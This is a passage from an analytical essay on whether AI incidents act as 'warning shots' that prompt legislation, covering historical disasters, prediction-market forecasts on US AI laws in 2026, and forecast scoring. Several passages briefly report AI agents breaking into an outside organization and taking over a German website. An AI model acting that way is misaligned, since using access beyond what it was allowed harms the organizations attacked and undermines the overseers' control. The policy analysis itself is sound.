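Skeptics reply that few plausible incidents would work as warning shots. An incident would have to come early enough for governments to act, happen suddenly, shock people, and surprise those who had dismissed the danger. The public would also have to blame AI and want less of it rather than more, and a workable policy would have to be available.

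Common scenarios fail at least one of these tests. A pandemic that someone caused with the help of AI would be sudden and terrible, but investigators might never establish AI's role, and governments might respond by using more AI to develop vaccines. A cyberattack on a power grid would be easier to trace to AI, but people already expect such attacks. If a military used AI to win battles, its rivals would want the same systems.

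This is a useful checklist, but past laws did not need every item on it. The harm from thalidomide emerged slowly and mostly outside the United States, yet Congress passed a broad drug law. Coxon's warnings harmed nobody and still seem to have stirred Congress more than the break-in did. The skeptics also want a response strong enough to stop companies from building AI systems far more capable than people, while the survival curve counts much weaker laws. The chance of some law could be 38 percent even if the chance of the law they want is very small.

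Another objection is that a near miss can reassure people. Because nothing terrible happened, a company can describe the incident as a bug it has fixed. The nuclear industry similarly presented the Three Mile Island accident as proof that its backup systems worked. Some advocates conclude that the public has to understand the danger beforehand to recognize a warning. That is plausible, although alarm in Congress rose within days of Coxon's post, which suggests many members were already prepared to believe it.

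International agreements appear to need more than a crisis. A comparison of past crises, including Chernobyl and Covid-19, suggests five conditions: an existing institution with technical expertise, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, governments whose interests align, and a solution ready to adopt. The best example is the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Scientists warned of the danger in 1974, but governments agreed on the treaty only after researchers reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. By then a UN agency was running negotiations and manufacturers were developing substitutes.

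No international body for AI has the standing that the atomic energy agency had in 1986, and the United States and China are competing over the technology. The best argument for this view is therefore that governments should build such a body before they need it. However, people identified the five conditions from a handful of well-known cases after seeing the results. WHO had the expertise and the membership, but its members still took more than three years to negotiate the pandemic treaty. The conditions also matter less for a national law, which can pass without harm abroad or agreement between rivals.

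The most pessimistic argument is based on Covid-19. The pandemic killed millions of people, but governments did little to prevent another. Pessimists point mainly to research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Few people have a financial stake in this research, while some of the world's richest companies depend on AI. Pessimists argue that if governments could not restrict the research after a pandemic, they won't restrict AI after a smaller disaster.

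One reply is that Covid-19 is a single, unfavorable case, because the origin of the virus is still in dispute and the emergency occupied governments for years. Congress did pass a modest preparedness law after 35.9 months, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for the riskiest experiments. Governments have also acted strongly on other threats, including terrorism after September 11, and they spent heavily to prevent computer failures in the year 2000 before any had happened. The argument still has force as a warning about the quality of the response, because after Covid-19 relief came quickly but prevention came late and was weak.

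### Where the comparison with past disasters is weakest

Assigning blame after an AI incident may depend on what companies disclose, whereas it was fairly easy after an oil spill. OpenAI identified itself five days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) described another case, in which OpenAI's agents took over a German website in May and company officials reportedly knew for weeks before the public did. Incidents that stay secret can't open a legislative window, so forecasts based on publicly known events may overstate how often AI harm leads to a law.

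AI has also harmed few people so far, but a disaster can lead to legislation without a very high death toll. The crash near Buffalo killed 50 people and led to a law, and the number of deaths made no clear difference to whether Swiss floods changed policy. The break-in had no victim whom voters could picture. The parents of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine made the harm from chatbots easier to picture, and California passed a chatbot law within a year of the first lawsuit, although Congress still has not passed one.

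AI also changes much faster than tankers or mines. This could help a bill pass, because new models keep producing new incidents, but it makes a slow response less useful. American railroads took twelve years to install the train control system that Congress ordered in 2008. An AI rule that took as long to implement would probably cover systems that nobody still used. The survival curve measures only when a law passes, not whether it is still relevant when it takes effect.

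The AI industry is unusual because a few companies dominate it and several have asked for limits. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by the end of that month OpenAI had joined Anthropic in pledging to slow development and had paused training of its most capable models. Industry consent helped the narrow mine safety law pass in 2006. But the companies' support was not enough in September 2026, when Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. The same companies signed the voluntary accord, and a company can support regulation in general while opposing every bill that would bind it.

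An AI crisis may lead governments to use more AI. If attackers use AI to find weaknesses in software, defenders will want equally capable models to repair them. Past windows have also helped both sides of a dispute, as when Republican legislatures loosened gun laws after mass shootings. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that in October some Democrats feared Republicans would use the weeks after the election to push through an AI bill of their own choosing. A forecast of "an AI law" should therefore specify whether a law that mainly blocks state rules would count.

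### What forecasters expected in 2026

Several platforms hosted forecasts on federal AI laws in 2026, and most of the estimates fell over the first half of the year. People bet real money on Polymarket and Kalshi, where a contract that pays a dollar if an event happens and trades at 30 cents implies a chance of about 30 percent. Manifold uses play money, and Metaculus collects forecasts without betting.

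The Polymarket contract covered bills that restrict how companies build, train, release or use AI. Its price fell from 30 cents on May 11 (Orrery, *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027*) to 13 cents by May 30 (Miller 2026, *Understanding the Low Odds of a Federal AI Safety Bill by 2027*) and 9 cents in early June (ClearMarket, *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027*). Kalshi's contract on a similar question fell from 32 percent in mid-March (Solflare, *Will AI regulation become law in 2026*) to 17 percent in early June.

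A broader question, *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, also counted executive orders that put safety requirements on developers because of their models' general capabilities. On Manifold, the probability was 37 percent in January, when only three people had traded, and 26 percent on May 9. It had jumped by about 12 points a few days before the May reading, after news that the White House was considering a system to vet new models. On July 26, ten days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, the Metaculus forecast, based on 820 forecasters, was 21 percent.

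| Question, all to be decided around the end of 2026 | Earlier estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety bill (Polymarket) | 30%, May 11 | 9%, early June |
| Law restricting language-model products (Kalshi) | 32%, mid-March | 17%, early June |
| Statute or executive order (Manifold) | 37%, January | 26%, May 9 |
| Statute or executive order (Metaculus) | | 21%, July 26 |

The Metaculus estimate is close to what the record would have given. Congress passed a law within five and a half months in 5 of the 28 American cases, or 18 percent, although Metaculus also counted executive orders. By December 4, with less than a month of the year left, the same cases gave a probability of about 4 percent. All of these estimates predate the September warnings, so they don't show how forecasters reacted to the warnings.

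Market prices need particular caution when few people trade. The Polymarket contract once fell seven points in a day on about $151 of trading, according to Orrery, and traders had bet only about $7,100 on the Kalshi contract by early June, according to ClearMarket's *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026*. By contrast, Kalshi's trading on the midterm elections passed $1.4 billion (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Kalshi’s midterm trading tops $1.4 billion*). Polymarket and Kalshi both predicted the Democratic victories before much of the press did, according to Political Wire's *Victorious Democrats Vow to Rein in Prediction Markets* (2026), but that is little evidence that their prices are reliable for contracts that hardly anyone trades.

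Small differences in wording also produce very different numbers. In February, Manifold's *What AI regulations will the US Congress pass into law* gave a 71 percent chance to new rules on deepfakes of real people and 26 percent to restrictions on the largest models. A law barring companies from offering AI companions to minors would probably count for Kalshi, whose rules include limits on particular uses, but not for Metaculus, which excludes rules aimed at a specific audience.

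Forecasts also depend on the deadline. In an October 2025 copy of Metaculus' *Will the U.S. have passed legislation that requires cybersecurity around AI models* (2023), forecasters gave a 10 percent chance that the United States would require cybersecurity around AI models before 2026, and an 85 percent chance before 2030. They put the chance of mandatory safety checks by January 2029, whether through a law, a regulation or an executive order, at 35 percent in August 2025 and 25 percent that November.

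Experts were also skeptical. RAND, an American research organization, questioned 24 specialists over three rounds in January and February 2025, and they became more doubtful with each round. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* concluded that comprehensive federal action was unlikely in the near term. That forecast was right for 2025, but it was made before the 2026 incidents.

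### How to score the forecasts

The simplest measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a 50 percent forecast always scores 0.25. For example, the final crowd forecast in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation* was a 1 percent chance that Congress would regulate AI systems in 2025. Congress did not, so the forecast scored 0.0001.

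That excellent score is weak evidence of forecasting skill, because nearly everyone expected the same result. The question's rules also excluded the Take It Down Act, because it dealt with publishing images rather than with AI systems. A forecast of "an AI-related law" in 2025 would have been right, so forecasters should fix the definition before the outcome is known.

Metaculus uses a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. One version is 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A forecast of 50 percent scores 0, and certainty in the right answer scores 100. In Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025), the community gave yes a 30 percent chance and the answer was no, so p is 0.7 and the score is 48.5.

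A single outcome will not show which reference class is best for AI. If Congress passes a law by December 4, 2027, the cyber forecast of 75 percent will get a Brier score of 0.06 and the pooled forecast of 38 percent will get 0.38. If it doesn't, the scores will be 0.56 and 0.14. Even if 38 percent is exactly right, it would take nearly 30 similar, independent cases to clearly distinguish the pooled forecast's advantage from chance.

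Forecasters can run a test on the historical cases in the meantime. The calculation below predicts whether a law came within a year of each of the 41 events, using only the other 40 cases each time, and averages the Brier scores.

| Method | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Always say 50 percent | 0.25 |
| Use all the other cases | 0.26 |
| Use other cases in the same sector, four sectors | 0.22 |
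| Use other cases in the same sector, five sectors | 0.18 |

Forecasts from the pooled rate were slightly less accurate than a constant forecast of 50 percent, while forecasts from the sector rates were more accurate. Choosing similar cases therefore seems worthwhile, even though the cyber class is so small. The five-sector result overstates the accuracy of the sector rates, because armed attacks were separated from crashes and financial collapses after their lags were known to differ.

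A fair test of forecasts about AI regulation would require a new forecast after every incident that meets a fixed threshold, such as a death that a court filing attributes to AI, or an AI system breaking into an outside organization. Forecasters would give separate probabilities for any law passed in response and for one that lets the government stop a dangerous model, within 6, 12 and 24 months. The results would include incidents that led to no law. This would help the two sides of the warning-shot debate see where they disagree, since someone who expects a law within a year and someone who expects no adequate law could both be right.
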